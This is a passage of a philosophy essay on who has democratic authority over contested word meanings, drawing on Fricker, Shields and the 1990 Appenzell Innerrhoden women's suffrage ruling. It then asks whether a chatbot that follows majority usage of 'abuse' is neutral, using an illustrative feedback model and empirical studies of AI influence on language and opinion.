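Long survival shows that a distinction was useful to people who could have dropped it. But Austin accepted that superstition and error get into ordinary language and sometimes survive there, and he said that ordinary language is only the first word, not the last. Reformers should therefore find out what an old distinction does before they change it, but they don't have to leave it alone. Critics have suspected that philosophers who only describe ordinary concepts are less neutral than they claim. Queloz and Bieber call the charge of conservatism one of the oldest against conceptual analysis, and name Ernest Gellner, Herbert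 Marcuse and Lewis Feuer among the first to make it.

### Who took part in shaping the meaning

In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), Miranda Fricker gives a reason to doubt that all speakers shape existing usage equally. Some groups have less access than others to the work, in fields such as law, journalism and politics, through which a society makes sense of its experience. Fricker calls this hermeneutical marginalisation. If it leaves someone unable to explain an important part of her life to others, or even to understand it herself, she suffers a hermeneutical injustice.

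Fricker's central example is Carmita Wood, who worked at Cornell University in the 1970s and left her job because a professor kept molesting her. When she applied for unemployment benefits, she had to say why she had left. She had no name for what had happened and gave personal reasons, and officials denied her claim. A group of women who met to discuss such experiences later settled on the term "sexual harassment".

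This weakens Austin's argument where it matters most to the social worker. A way of speaking can survive because the people it serves badly can't replace it. The husbands in the invented country may well have found it useful to call their marriages strict, but we can't tell from the word's survival whether their wives agreed.

But knowing that some people were excluded from shaping a concept isn't enough to decide what should replace it. Wood and her friends added a new term, but the social worker wants to change a word that other people already use. Many survivors of beatings want to keep the narrow sense, and they had no more influence on the law or the newspapers than the controlled partners did.

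### Conceptual domination by defenders and by reformers

A hermeneutical injustice can occur without a culprit, but *Conceptual Domination* (Shields 2021) describes cases that have one. People engage in conceptual domination when they use institutions and institutional authority to get their view of a concept widely adopted and enforced, and do so because it serves interests unrelated to finding the best view. Shields draws on Iris Young's view that people are dominated when others can determine the conditions of their actions and they have no say in return.

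One of his examples is a memo that Jay Bybee, then an assistant attorney general in the US Justice Department, issued in 2002. The memo counted physical pain as torture only if it was as intense as the pain of a serious injury such as organ failure. This definition allowed interrogators to waterboard prisoners. The legal scholar David Luban told Congress in 2009 that the memo never cited *United States v. Lee*, which any lawyer could have found in a few seconds. In that case, a court upheld the convictions of law enforcement officials for waterboarding prisoners.

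Shields treats such poor reasoning as a sign of domination, along with using one's office to avoid a debate and refusing to engage with those entitled to take part in it. None of these signs is conclusive. Bybee maintained that he had given honest advice, and Shields replies that people can be wrong about their own motives.

He also discusses a bill on pyramid schemes that came before Congress in 2017. Lobbyists for multi-level marketing companies, whose sellers earn money partly by recruiting other sellers, had helped draft it. The bill defined a pyramid scheme as one that pays people for recruiting and not mainly for sales to "ultimate users". But it counted a company's own sellers as ultimate users, so a company that sold only to them could have escaped the definition. The bill's supporters promoted it as a clear rule that would help catch fraud.

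In these cases powerful people tried to change or fix a definition in their favour, but they can also dominate others by defending an established one. Suppose the chief justice of the invented country knows that the wider sense of "abuse" would apply to his own marriage, and therefore forbids his judges to hear evidence about wages. His reason for enforcing the established sense has nothing to do with its merits.

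Reformers can do the same. Shields points out that philosophers edit journals, supervise students and hand out invitations, and may use this influence to shut out rival views for the sake of their careers. Appearing open to criticism doesn't prove that someone is. He describes a manager who holds regular meetings to hear his employees' ideas and never acts on them. If the social worker invited the carers to six consultations but had already promised a donor that the definition wouldn't change, she would be no more open to criticism than the manager.

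In a later paper, Shields advises that before conceptual engineers try to revise a concept, they check whether people with institutional authority regularly try to impose it. If the social worker finds that the police keep the narrow sense in use through their training manual, she may achieve more by getting other people a say in the manual than by publishing a better definition.

His account works less well for usage that a society has inherited. Whoever first enforced it may be long dead, and most people who now speak that way only want others to understand them. The account also leaves open whether the concept is any good, since a lobbyist with bad motives could push for a fair definition and an honest inquirer could arrive at a harmful one. Shields even allows that domination is sometimes justified, as when legislators cut short a dispute among experts because they have to act in a public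 health emergency.

### Three accounts of democracy

We have seen that existing usage deserves some weight, both as evidence and because people rely on it. Whether it also has democratic authority depends partly on what makes a decision democratic.

The account of democracy that seems most favourable to majority usage counts everybody's preference equally and lets the larger number win. But using a word in a certain sense isn't the same as preferring that sense. Suppose that, of a hundred speakers in the invented country, eighty use "abuse" in the established sense and twenty use the revised sense. Half of the eighty might prefer the revised sense but keep to the established one because they expect everyone else to. Then sixty of the hundred prefer the revised sense, though only twenty use it. Somebody would have to ask them to find this out, perhaps through a referendum. The result might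 settle how officials use the word, but the losing side could go on using the other sense and campaigning for it, as losing parties do after elections.

According to deliberative accounts, a decision gets its authority from an argument among equals in which anyone it affects can object and expect an answer. Few words got their meanings this way, but the established sense of "abuse" would earn some authority if the neighbours had listened to the controlled partners and still had good reasons to keep it. On this account, a reformer owes other people reasons but doesn't have to follow their usage while she argues. Kitsik's complaint about engineers who reshape people's concepts without consulting them becomes especially serious, because a covert revision skips the argument that could have justified it. The account's drawback is that real arguments favour people who speak well and often end without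 agreement.

A third view is that no decision is ever final, and that a society is democratic as long as people who lose can keep challenging the result with some chance of success. Queloz and Bieber are sympathetic to this view. They think liberal democracies refrain from controlling political concepts partly out of respect for those who contest the majority's will. People should be free to understand values such as equality and justice differently from each other and from the state. On this view, a reformer who departs from majority usage is doing what any citizen should be able to do. But it also limits what she may do once she has won, since the carers and the survivors must still be able to explain what they object to.

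| Account | What would give the established sense authority | What a reformer may do | What she should avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting preferences | Most people prefer it when someone asks them all on equal terms | Use the revised sense, campaign for it and ask for a count | Using public office to override a fair vote |
| Deliberation | It has survived an open argument that included the people it harms | Depart from it openly and give her reasons | Spreading the revised sense without telling people |
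| Continuing contestation | Only the continuing freedom to challenge it, so its authority is provisional | Depart from it as a way of challenging it | Leaving her opponents without words for their objections |

None of these accounts gives a sense authority just because most people use it, but they differ on how the school board should decide which sense of "abuse" its textbooks will use. If preferences are what counts, the board should find out which sense people want. A deliberative democrat would tell it to hold hearings before deciding and make sure controlled partners can speak at them. Someone who values contestation would probably want the textbooks to print both senses, so pupils can join the dispute later.

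### When a word decides who may vote

All three accounts assume that we already know whose preferences, arguments or challenges count, but some concepts determine whose do. Suppose there is a vote on whether "citizen" includes women. Letting only men vote presupposes that it doesn't, while letting all adults vote presupposes that it does. No electorate is neutral between the two answers, so a vote can't fairly settle the question. We can call this the membership problem.

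Appenzell Innerrhoden had this problem in 1990. It is the smallest Swiss canton by population, with 13,656 inhabitants in 1989 (Caduff, *Die Einführung des Frauenstimmrechts im Kanton Appenzell Innerrhoden*, 2013). Its highest authority is the Landsgemeinde, an open-air assembly that votes by show of hands. Men bring a sword or dagger as proof of their right to vote. Swiss women gained the federal vote in 1971, but each canton could still decide whether they voted in cantonal affairs. Swissinfo's *Appenzell Inner Rhoden women celebrate 25 years of the vote* (2015) reports that the canton's men refused in 1973 and again in 1982 to let women vote.

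The canton's constitution gave the vote to all resident *Landleute*, roughly "people of the land", and to "the other Swiss" living there, if they were at least twenty and on the register. Neither phrase mentions men, but the authorities had always taken both to mean only men. They could point to another paragraph of the same article, which made it possible to give women the vote in church and school matters. That paragraph would have been unnecessary if women could already vote on everything.

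In April 1989 a resident, Theresa Rohner, asked to take part in that month's assembly. The cantonal government refused, and she complained to the Federal Supreme Court, which suspended her case until the assembly had voted again. On 29 April 1990 the cantonal government and parliament proposed a new wording that named female and male citizens separately. The men rejected it by six to four, according to the court's judgment, which the government attached to its minutes, the *Protokoll der Standeskommission des Kantons Appenzell I. Rh* (1991). The Rosa-Luxemburg-Stiftung, a political foundation, says that the men settled the matter in 28 seconds, to cheers, and that Rohner received anonymous threats.

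A month later, 53 women and 49 men filed their own complaints. The judges dismissed Rohner's complaint on procedural grounds but heard the others. The men already had the vote, but the judges explained that voters have a right to a correctly composed electorate. If the canton was wrongly excluding women, it was also violating the men's right to vote.

On 27 November 1990 the court decided for the complainants. legalanthology.ch's *The Protection of Political Rights for Woman in the Swiss Cantons* summarises its reasoning, which went roughly as follows:

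1. Judges should read legal rules in the way that best fits present circumstances and views, and should give up an older reading if these have changed.
2. Since 1981 the federal constitution had required the cantons, as well as the federal state, to treat men and women equally.
3. The constitution also left cantonal voting rights to the cantons, but this provision did not take precedence over the later equality clause. It still had a use, for example in allowing cantons to set different voting ages.
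4. The canton had had nine years to comply.
5. The existing words for citizens and other Swiss nationals therefore included women, with immediate effect.

The court had rejected similar arguments from women in 1923 and 1928, and again in a complaint that 1,414 women from French-speaking Switzerland brought in 1956. In that last case it said that counting women as "Swiss citizens" for voting purposes would go against what the makers of the constitution had unambiguously intended, so any change was up to the legislature. In 1990 the court left the text as it was and gave the old words a revised sense for a legal purpose, so it did not need to claim that *Landleute* had included women all along.

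### Whether the court was entitled to do it

The cantonal government regretted the ruling on constitutional grounds, but admitted in the same minutes that the judges had solved a big problem for the canton. It wanted such conflicts resolved by amending the federal constitution, before anyone went to court. At the first assembly with women, in 1991, one speaker called the ruling "outside interference", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Male Voters’ Bastion Falls in Switzerland*.

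The objectors have a reasonable case. The complainants themselves acknowledged that in 1981 the federal government and most of parliament had expected the cantons to keep their freedom over voting rights. The canton could also still have admitted women by its own vote. The men of neighbouring Appenzell Ausserrhoden had done so in 1989. In Innerrhoden, a committee had already decided to launch a new initiative, according to the Standeskommission's minutes for June 1990. The initiative was due to go to the assembly in 1991, and the court did not wait. But the cantonal government had told the court in October that it would welcome a decision as soon as possible.

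The complainants answered that nobody had told the voters of 1981 that equality would not extend to cantonal elections. They argued that any such exception should have been written into the constitution, and that even if one existed, it could only have been temporary and its time had run out. They could have added that the women of Innerrhoden were part of the federal electorate that adopted the equality clause in 1981, but not of the cantonal electorate that refused them the vote in cantonal elections in 1990.

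This last point is the strongest, because it doesn't depend on what the politicians of 1981 expected. The men's vote could not justify excluding women, since it only counted as the canton's decision if the exclusion was already justified. We don't know how a vote of all adults would have gone. If there were as many women as men and everyone had voted, the proposal would have needed the support of more than six in ten women to pass. But even if most women had opposed it, it is hard to see why that should have kept Rohner from voting.

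The membership problem shows that the men were not entitled to settle the question alone, but not that judges were entitled to settle it. The judges' authority came from the federal constitution, and someone who thinks they misread it can object to the ruling while agreeing that women should have had the vote.

People also disagreed about why the men had resisted for so long. Mock (1988), in *Das Frauenstimmrecht in Appenzell Innerrhoden*, found it superficial to blame traditionalism or fear for the assembly, and suspected patriarchal thinking. She noticed that the arguments she heard in Appenzell were ones people in France and England had used two hundred years earlier. If she was right, the men defending the canton's independence were partly defending patriarchal views, though this doesn't make the constitutional objection wrong.

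About half of the 4,000 people at the 1991 assembly were women. Swissinfo quotes a witness who found the opponents surprisingly calm. *Angela Koller* (Wenger, 2025) reports that the assembly elected its first female head of government in April 2025. The canton now seems to approve of the ruling, but the ruling created the electorate that seems to approve of it. Neither this approval nor the men's refusal can therefore settle whether the court was entitled to act.

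The word "abuse" doesn't normally decide who may vote, but it could. The canton's 1872 constitution originally denied the vote to bankrupts and to people who had received criminal sentences. If the invented country took the vote away from convicted abusers, a wider definition of abuse could disenfranchise some of the carers who might otherwise have helped reverse it. The social worker should then ask parliament to separate the question of what counts as abuse from the question of who may vote before it changes the definition.

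### Cappelen's doubts about "democracy"

In 1991 Landammann B. Graf, one of the canton's leading politicians, told its parliament that most citizens regarded the assembly as the original form of democracy, and that the lack of votes for women had harmed the canton (Grosser Rat Appenzell Innerrhoden, 1991). Someone who called the old men-only assembly undemocratic might have agreed with him about every fact and disagreed only about how to use the word "democracy".

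Cappelen (2023), in *The Concept of Democracy*, thinks that such cases are common and that in many or most contexts we should stop using the words "democracy" and "democratic" and use the better terms we already have. He argues that the words are defective. He thinks they most likely have no meaning at all, and that if they do have one, it is probably far from what people suppose. Ordinary speakers and experts disagree about what counts as a democracy, nobody defers to anyone else about it, and politicians exploit the warm feelings that the word arouses. Cappelen isn't arguing against elections, and he takes no position on how groups should make decisions.

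Following Cappelen's advice, the two sides in Innerrhoden could have asked whether women who live in the canton should vote in its assembly, and who should decide if the men say no. They would still have disagreed, so the dispute was not merely about a word, but it would have been clearer what they disagreed about. The advice seems good here, at least for people who want to work out an answer. It is less attractive for someone in Rohner's position. She could say that the men wouldn't let her vote, but calling this undemocratic also accuses them of betraying something they claim to value. The social worker wants to keep the word "abuse" for a similar reason.

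We can also argue against a ministry of concepts without using the word "democracy", by saying that officials should not control the terms in which people judge them. Likewise, we can replace the question of whether the established sense of "abuse" has democratic authority with plainer ones: who took part in shaping it, how many people would choose it if asked, and whether the people it harms can object and be understood. In the invented country, the controlled partners had very little part in shaping that sense, and nobody has counted how many people would choose it. The controlled partners can object, but when they describe their marriages, most of their neighbours hear a complaint about a strict husband.

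## Asking whether following majority usage is neutral

The woman without her wages consults a chatbot. The company that makes it wants to stay out of the dispute over the word "abuse", so it has the chatbot use the word as four in five speakers do. When she describes her marriage, the chatbot tells her that this is not abuse. The social worker complains, and the company replies that it has taken no side because its chatbot uses the word as most people in the country do.

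### Neutrality of aim, treatment and effect

Political philosophers have long asked what it would take for a government to be neutral between religions or ways of life, and some of their distinctions also apply to senses of a word. The company is neutral in *aim* if it didn't choose its rule to help one sense of "abuse" prevail. It is neutral in *treatment* if its chatbot treats both senses equally well. It is neutral in *effect* if, some years later, each sense is about as common as it would have been without the chatbot. John Rawls, in *Political Liberalism* (1993), thought that a just state could be neutral in aim but that neutrality of effect was impracticable, because lasting institutions always help some ways of life gain followers and cause others to lose them.

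The company can probably claim neutrality of aim. We could check by asking whether it would update the chatbot if most speakers switched to the revised sense. If it would refuse, we would suspect that it wanted to protect the established sense. Its real motive may just be to avoid complaints. That motive doesn't favour either sense as such, although a large group can usually complain more loudly than a small one.

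Neutrality of treatment is harder to judge. The rule "use whichever sense has more speakers" mentions neither sense, so in one way it treats them alike. But under this rule the chatbot always uses the established sense and never the revised one. Suppose a town library has eighty members who want novels and twenty who want poetry, and it buys only novels. Even if the library would have bought only poetry had the numbers been reversed, the poetry readers would still have a grievance, and most of us would think it fairer to spend a fifth of the budget on poetry. A yes-or-no answer is harder to divide than a book budget, but that difficulty doesn't make it neutral to answer only in the established sense.

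The chatbot can't solve the problem by avoiding the word "abusive". *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of people writing with an AI assistant that makes suggestions at the cursor, points out that any assistant has to choose some framings, examples or arguments over others, even if it avoids open politics. If the chatbot declines to say whether the marriage is abusive but calls the husband "strict", it still describes him as the neighbours do.

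Whether following majority usage has a neutral effect depends on how many people adopt the chatbot's usage and on how the word would have been used otherwise.

### The old charge of conservatism

Philosophers had a similar argument about neutrality in the middle of the twentieth century. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ordinary Language Philosophy* describes ordinary-language philosophy, which Austin practised at Oxford, as above all a method, the close study of how people use expressions. Its practitioners often said they were only describing. Ludwig Wittgenstein, whose later work has much in common with theirs, wrote that philosophy "leaves everything as it is".

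Critics took this as an admission. According to CounterPunch's *Was Wittgenstein a Conservative?* (2014), Bertrand Russell thought that Wittgenstein's appeal to the ordinary expressed a bourgeois fear of change. Ernest Gellner, in *Words and Things* (1959), accused the Oxford philosophers of inferring how people ought to use words from how they do use them. Herbert Marcuse objected on more political grounds in *One-Dimensional Man* (1964). He thought that ordinary people's speech already contained the language of their masters and of advertisers, so a philosophy that took this speech as its standard could not criticise the society that produced it.

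The usual reply is that describing a usage doesn't endorse it. The political theorist Alan Wertheimer discussed the dispute in a 1976 article, "Is Ordinary Language Analysis Conservative?" A philosopher can describe exactly how the neighbours use "strict" and detest that usage. Her description may even help the social worker, who needs to know what people infer from the word before she can argue with them. In *Pitkin's Wittgenstein*, Abdul Aziz accepts the political theorist Hanna Pitkin's criticisms of the conservative reading of Wittgenstein, but thinks it equally unlikely that we should read him as a liberal. This suggests that the method itself is politically neutral.

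The reply is right about description, but people rarely only describe usage. Graham (1985), in *Regulative Political Theory*, thinks the ordinary-language method is conservative about concepts, and that this may go unnoticed when someone uses the method instead of discussing it. His example is a set of arguments about liberty by the political theorist J. Roland Pennock. Graham says they rely on the method at crucial points, and so give unjustified support to negative liberty, the idea that people are free when nobody interferes with them. A theorist who argues this way may never have decided to endorse ordinary usage, but still uses it as a premise in an argument about how to live, which biases the conclusion.

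The chatbot could tell the woman that most people in her country use "abuse" only for bodily violence. Like the lexicographer's definition, this is true whichever sense is better. If the chatbot instead answers "No, this is not abuse", it uses the established sense to make a claim about her marriage, and she may decide to stay because of it. The lexicographer's defence therefore doesn't work for a chatbot that follows the majority, because the chatbot is using the sense and not just reporting it.

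Following majority usage requires an accurate description of it. In *Language and Political Theory* (1975), Albritton criticizes T. D. Weldon, who had argued in *The Vocabulary of Politics* (1953) that much of political philosophy rests on a misunderstanding of language. According to Albritton, Weldon never established how political words are ordinarily used, but relied on intuition and called the result ordinary usage. A company with billions of pages of text is less likely to rely on intuition, but it still has to decide what to count.

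### Choosing which majority to follow

Suppose 70 of 100 speakers use a word in a narrow sense and write one text each, while the other 30 use it in a broad sense and write five each. The narrow sense has 70% of the speakers, but the broad sense has 150 of the 220 texts, or about 68%. A company that wants to follow the majority can defend choosing either sense.

Language models learn from texts, so people who write more have more influence on them unless somebody corrects for this. Campaigners, journalists and academics write a lot, while a woman whose husband reads her messages probably writes very little, and nothing about her marriage. The bias can also favour established meanings. If the texts include a century of court reports, many examples of the established sense of "abuse" will come from judges who have since died.

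It is also increasingly unclear whose usage a text shows. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,501 British adults gave their views on political propositions, and one of three AI models turned each view into a paragraph. The researchers asked participants to edit the paragraph until it reflected their opinion, but participants made changes only 23% of the time, and most of these were small. If such a paragraph used "abuse" in the sense the model usually gives it, that usage would probably remain under the person's name, and a later count would include it as human usage. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites an estimate that at least 13.5% of the 2024 abstracts in PubMed, a database of medical research, had been processed by a language model.

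Language models also don't automatically talk like the texts they learned from. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) compares how two versions of Meta's model Llama continued the same medical abstracts, one from before and one from after the training in which developers adjust a model to people's stated preferences. The adjusted version used 814 words significantly more often than the unadjusted one, and 813 of these more often than human authors did. This suggests that a company would have to work at making its model follow majority usage, although the evidence is about how often a model uses words, not what the words mean when it uses them.

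Counting speakers instead of texts doesn't remove the choice. Suppose that in another country, 40 of 100 speakers call only violence "abuse", 35 also include taking a partner's wages, and 25 include both of these as well as persistent insults. The narrowest sense is the most popular, but 60 of the 100 would say that taking a partner's wages is abuse. A chatbot that uses the most popular sense will tell the woman no, while one that gives the most popular answer about her case will tell her yes.

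The difficulty can arise even when everyone agrees about what a word means. Suppose all speakers think an employer exploits a worker if and only if the employer gains unfairly from the work and the worker has no acceptable alternative. They consider a restaurant that pays a dishwasher very little, and they disagree about the facts.

| Speakers | Does the restaurant gain unfairly? | Does the dishwasher lack an acceptable alternative? | Is it exploitation? |
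|---|---|---|---|
| One third | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One third | Yes | No | No |
| One third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority answer | Yes | Yes | No |

Two thirds think that the restaurant gains unfairly, and two thirds think that the dishwasher has no acceptable alternative. By the definition that everyone accepts, these two majority views imply that the restaurant exploits him, but two thirds deny that it does. Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox, because the same thing can happen on a court with several judges. In 2002 Christian List and Philip Pettit proved more generally that no way of combining people's judgements can guarantee complete and consistent answers if it has to work for every combination of views and treat all people, and all the propositions, alike.

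A chatbot that calls this exploitation contradicts most people's verdict. If it says this is not exploitation, it contradicts either the definition or what most people think about one of the conditions. It could look at the facts and apply the definition itself, but whichever answer it gave, it would side with one third of the speakers.

Counting how people use a word still has some value. For most words, the same sense is the most common by any reasonable method, and the company could choose its method before it sees the results. If it tries several methods and keeps the one whose result it likes, it can no longer claim neutrality of aim.

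### A model of a word under reform

Neutrality of effect is easier to think about with numbers. The numbers in the model below are invented for illustration, and nobody has estimated them for a real word.

Suppose that 60% of speakers use a word in its established sense and 40% use a revised sense. Each year, reformers persuade 5% of the people who still use the established sense to leave it. After that, a random tenth of all speakers adopt whichever sense they hear from an AI assistant. If *s* is the share of speakers with the established sense, and *a* is the share of the assistant's answers that use it, the share a year later is

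0.9 × 0.95*s* + 0.1*a*.

An assistant that always uses the established sense has *a* = 1, and one that always uses the revised sense has *a* = 0. An assistant can also divide its answers in proportion to current usage, so that *a* is 0.95*s*, the share just after the reformers' work. The formula then gives 0.95*s*, the same result as with no assistant.

| What the assistant does | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 4 | Year 10 | Established sense loses its majority |
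|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| There is no assistant | 57.0% | 54.2% | 48.9% | 35.9% | In year 4 |
| Answers in proportion to current usage | 57.0% | 54.2% | 48.9% | 35.9% | In year 4 |
| Always uses the majority sense | 61.3% | 62.4% | 64.2% | 67.1% | Never |
| Always uses the revised sense | 51.3% | 43.9% | 32.1% | 12.5% | In year 2 |
| Always uses the revised sense, and reformers persuade nobody | 54.0% | 48.6% | 39.4% | 20.9% | In year 2 |

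The reformers win in the fourth year without an assistant, but they never win with an assistant that follows the majority, even though they are just as persuasive. The established sense's share climbs towards 69% and stays there, because at that level the assistant brings back as many people each year as the reformers win over. For a word like "abuse", whose established sense starts at 80%, the reform would take ten years without an assistant. With one that follows the majority, that share would fall towards 69% and the reform would stall, even if the company behind the assistant had never argued against anybody.

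The same rule works against the established sense once it loses its majority. If the assistant arrives only in the fifth year, when the established sense is at 48.9%, the assistant follows the new majority. The established sense then falls to 41.8% within a year, compared with 46.4% without the assistant. The rule therefore favours whichever sense is ahead when the assistant arrives, and that timing is a poor reason for either sense to prevail.

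Following majority usage reduces variety even when nobody is trying to change what a word means. If we remove the reformers from the model, an assistant that follows the majority still raises the established sense's share from 60% to 86% in ten years. The minority sense that declines might be a regional or religious one that its speakers were happy with.

The results for leading should worry reformers as well as their critics. If the assistant always uses the revised sense, the majority changes in the second year even if the reformers persuade nobody. This is the easy implementation that Queloz and Bieber fear. The social worker might be glad of the result, but she couldn't learn from it whether her neighbours found her arguments convincing.

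Answering in proportion to usage is neutral in effect, at least compared with having no assistant, but it gives people in the same situation different answers. Of every ten women who describe the same marriage in the first year, about six are told that it isn't abuse and four that it is, and which answer each woman gets is a matter of chance. The reformers can also object that this rule preserves the current state of the debate, including any unfairness in whose views are heard.

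The rule also requires current data. If the assistant keeps dividing its answers 60 to 40 because it learned from old texts, the established sense loses its majority in the fifth year instead of the fourth, and its share never falls below 41%.

All these results depend on how many people the assistant influences. If it sets the usage of 2% of speakers a year, following the majority delays the reform from the fourth year to the sixth but doesn't stop it. If reformers persuade 5% a year, the reform stalls only if the assistant sets the usage of more than about 4.8% of speakers. The model also assumes that everyone uses the same assistant, that nobody resists it, and that speakers don't copy each other. Whether following the majority is neutral in effect therefore depends largely on how people respond to these systems, which is an empirical question.

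### Search engines and mental pictures

Before chatbots were common, the psychologists Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022) studied this kind of influence in *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*. They looked at whether a society's gender inequality affects search results, and whether those results in turn affect users. They searched Google Images for "person" in the main language of each country, first in 37 countries and three months later in 52. In countries with more gender inequality, the results tended to show a higher proportion of men.

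Vlasceanu and Amodio then showed 130 Americans image search results for four trades that few of them knew, such as "peruker", an old word for a wigmaker. For some trades, nine in ten of the people pictured were men, as in the results for "person" in Hungary or Turkey. For others, half were men, as in Iceland or Finland. Before seeing the pictures, participants thought a member of any of these trades was more likely to be a man. After the balanced pictures, they chose a woman as the more likely member 58% of the time, compared with 31% after the mostly male pictures. They were also more likely to choose a woman when asked to hire one of two applicants.

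The mostly male pictures hardly changed participants' initial views. A system that mirrors an existing bias may therefore seem to have no influence, because its users' views stay the same. We can see the influence only by comparing them with people who saw something else. In a similar experiment with 137 people, however, pictures of mostly men made participants' idea of the trade more male, and pictures of mostly women made it more female.

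This comes closer to testing concepts than most of the research does, but it tests prototypes, people's ideas of a typical member of a category. Someone who pictures a peruker as a man will still call a woman who makes wigs a peruker, so what the word covers hasn't changed. Similarly, people might picture bruises when they hear the word "abuse". They may then be slow to recognise a case without bruises, but that isn't the same as believing that abuse requires violence.

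*Online images amplify gender bias* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024) compares how images and text affect gender associations. In an experiment, 423 Americans looked up occupations in Google Images or Google News, or looked up unrelated things such as apples. They then rated which gender they associated with each occupation, from −1 for female to 1 for male. Ratings from people who had looked at images were on average 0.06 further from zero. Ratings from people who had read text did not differ significantly from those of people who had looked up unrelated things.

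This test measures associations, and its result for text is a reason to be careful about chatbots, which mostly answer in words. But news articles often don't mention the gender of the people they describe, while a chatbot that the woman asks about her marriage addresses the disputed question directly.

Guilbeault and colleagues also asked 2,500 people about the gender they expected in thousands of social categories. News text associated the categories with men less than these people did, while Google's images did so slightly more. A system could learn from both and still not follow what most people think.

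### Chatbots and word choice

The best evidence on whether language models influence usage concerns word choice. In *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025) compared about 11 million words of unscripted science and technology podcasts from before 2022 with about as many from after it. They looked at 20 words that chatbots tend to overuse, such as "delve", "boast" and "meticulous". Fourteen had become more common and six less common, and the overall increase was moderate but statistically significant. Synonyms of these words showed no clear trend. "Crucial" and "realm" declined significantly, which is the opposite of what we would expect if people were simply imitating chatbots. Anderson and colleagues leave open whether AI caused the shift.

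*Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) goes further towards showing a cause. The latest version covers 737,083 hours of podcasts, from which the researchers tried to exclude scripted speech. For each word that ChatGPT favours, they predicted its later use from other words whose use had followed a similar path before ChatGPT's release. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" appeared in about 44% more science and technology episodes than they had predicted.

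Use of "delve" then fell, and by the end of the data in April 2026 it was below its expected level. People had begun to joke about the word as a sign of AI writing, and OpenAI's newer models used it less. "Boast" and "meticulous" stayed more common. Speakers can therefore resist a chatbot's vocabulary once they notice it. They might find a change in a word's meaning harder to resist, because a word like "abuse" sounds the same in both senses.

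Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment with 496 people, who played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The researchers randomly chose which word the chatbot would use from each pair of synonyms, such as "mug" and "cup". During the game, participants used the chatbot's word in 61% of their descriptions and the alternative in 17%. After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures without the chatbot, using its word in 58% of descriptions and the alternative in 23%. Only 15 people noticed anything about the chatbot's choice of words.

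Each person was randomly assigned the word they encountered, so the chatbot clearly caused the difference. But the test came only minutes later, and participants lost nothing by saying "mug". They didn't have to change their idea of what counts as a mug, and they had no moral or financial interest in the outcome. The carer with the dementia patient's bank card has much more reason to resist a new use of "abuse".

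People copy each other's words too. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) reports a study in which people typing to one company's language models picked up their wording about as much as people pick up each other's. In another study, of spoken dialogue, people copied the same partner's sentence structures less when they believed the partner was artificial. So a chatbot may influence each person's wording no more than a neighbour does, but it may talk to millions of people rather than dozens.

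### Opinions and feedback loops

AI systems can also change what people think about a political question. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, reports two experiments with 2,582 participants. Participants wrote about a public issue while an assistant suggested sentence completions that favoured one side. In a survey afterwards, the attitudes of people who had used it had moved towards that side. The issues included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

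These experiments measure people's opinions. A persuaded person might also start using a word like "cruel" differently, but a survey of attitudes can't distinguish that from a change of opinion.

The experiments also follow influence only from the system to its users, but a system that follows majority usage learns from its users as well. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) study the resulting loop in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*. In their mathematical model, one assistant and a number of users try to estimate a quantity. Each user combines her own measurements with the assistant's estimate, which is based on what the users believe. The users don't realise that this estimate already contains their own views, so they count the same evidence twice and become more confident. The assistant then learns from their increased confidence and passes it back to them.

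The outcome depends on how much the assistant and its users trust each other's views. Let *N* be the number of participants including the assistant, λ₁ the weight the assistant gives to each user's view, and λ₂ the weight each user gives to the assistant's, where 1 means as much weight as one's own view. If (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ is no greater than 1, everyone's estimate approaches the truth. If it is greater than 1, the group becomes confident of something false. With 100 users, this happens even if both weights are only slightly above 0.1. But people may trust a source less when it averages a very large crowd, so millions of users are not certain to go wrong.

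This model assumes that there is a true value to find. If Haslanger's externalism is right, speakers can be wrong about the boundary of "abuse", and the model applies fairly directly. If the boundary is wherever speakers put it, they can't converge on a false one. The double counting matters in either case, because a company that surveys usage every year to follow it will partly be counting the answers its own chatbot gave the year before.

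Qiu and colleagues looked for such a loop in two other ways. In one, they used a small language model to simulate 100 people, gave them opinions from an internet debating forum, and let them repeatedly consult an authority that summarised the group's views. On all four topics, the simulated people's opinions converged near one extreme. The simulated people had instructions to consult the authority and update their views, so the result shows how a loop could work, but not that real people behave this way.

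Qiu and colleagues also analysed a year of conversations between 167,062 people and ChatGPT models, and measured how varied the users' moral, political and religious concepts were. On their main measure, variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. It turned downwards at each of the three dates when a new model version replaced an old one. When they followed the most active users individually, all six estimates pointed towards a loss of variety after such changes, but only two were statistically significant. They describe the evidence as preliminary and aren't sure why the drops occurred.

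Their measure records which concepts people bring up, not what they mean by the words. If everyone started asking about abuse, variety would fall even if they disagreed as much as ever about what abuse is. The measure also might not change if everyone came to share the established sense of "abuse" but kept asking about the same range of subjects.

None of these studies tests whether an AI system can move the boundary of a moral word. To find out, researchers could randomly assign people to discuss household disputes for several weeks with an assistant that uses "abuse" narrowly, broadly or not at all. Later, without the assistant, the participants would judge which of several new cases were abuse, how harmful each was and whether a court should intervene. If people who had heard the broad sense called more cases abuse but judged the harm the same, the assistant had probably changed how they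 used the word. If they also judged the harm to be greater, it might have changed their beliefs about households. The researchers would have to ask again after a year, because people can drop usage they pick up from a chatbot, as they did with "delve". That would give a figure to compare with the 4.8% in the model.

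## Deciding which sense of a contested moral word an AI system should use

The company that makes the chatbot can't wait a year for the results of such an experiment, because the woman without her wages wants an answer tonight. Whatever the chatbot tells her, the company is applying some policy on the word "abuse". The five main options are to use the majority's sense, lead with the revised sense, report the competing senses, adopt whichever sense the setting or the user has fixed, or avoid the word and describe the facts.

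### Five policies

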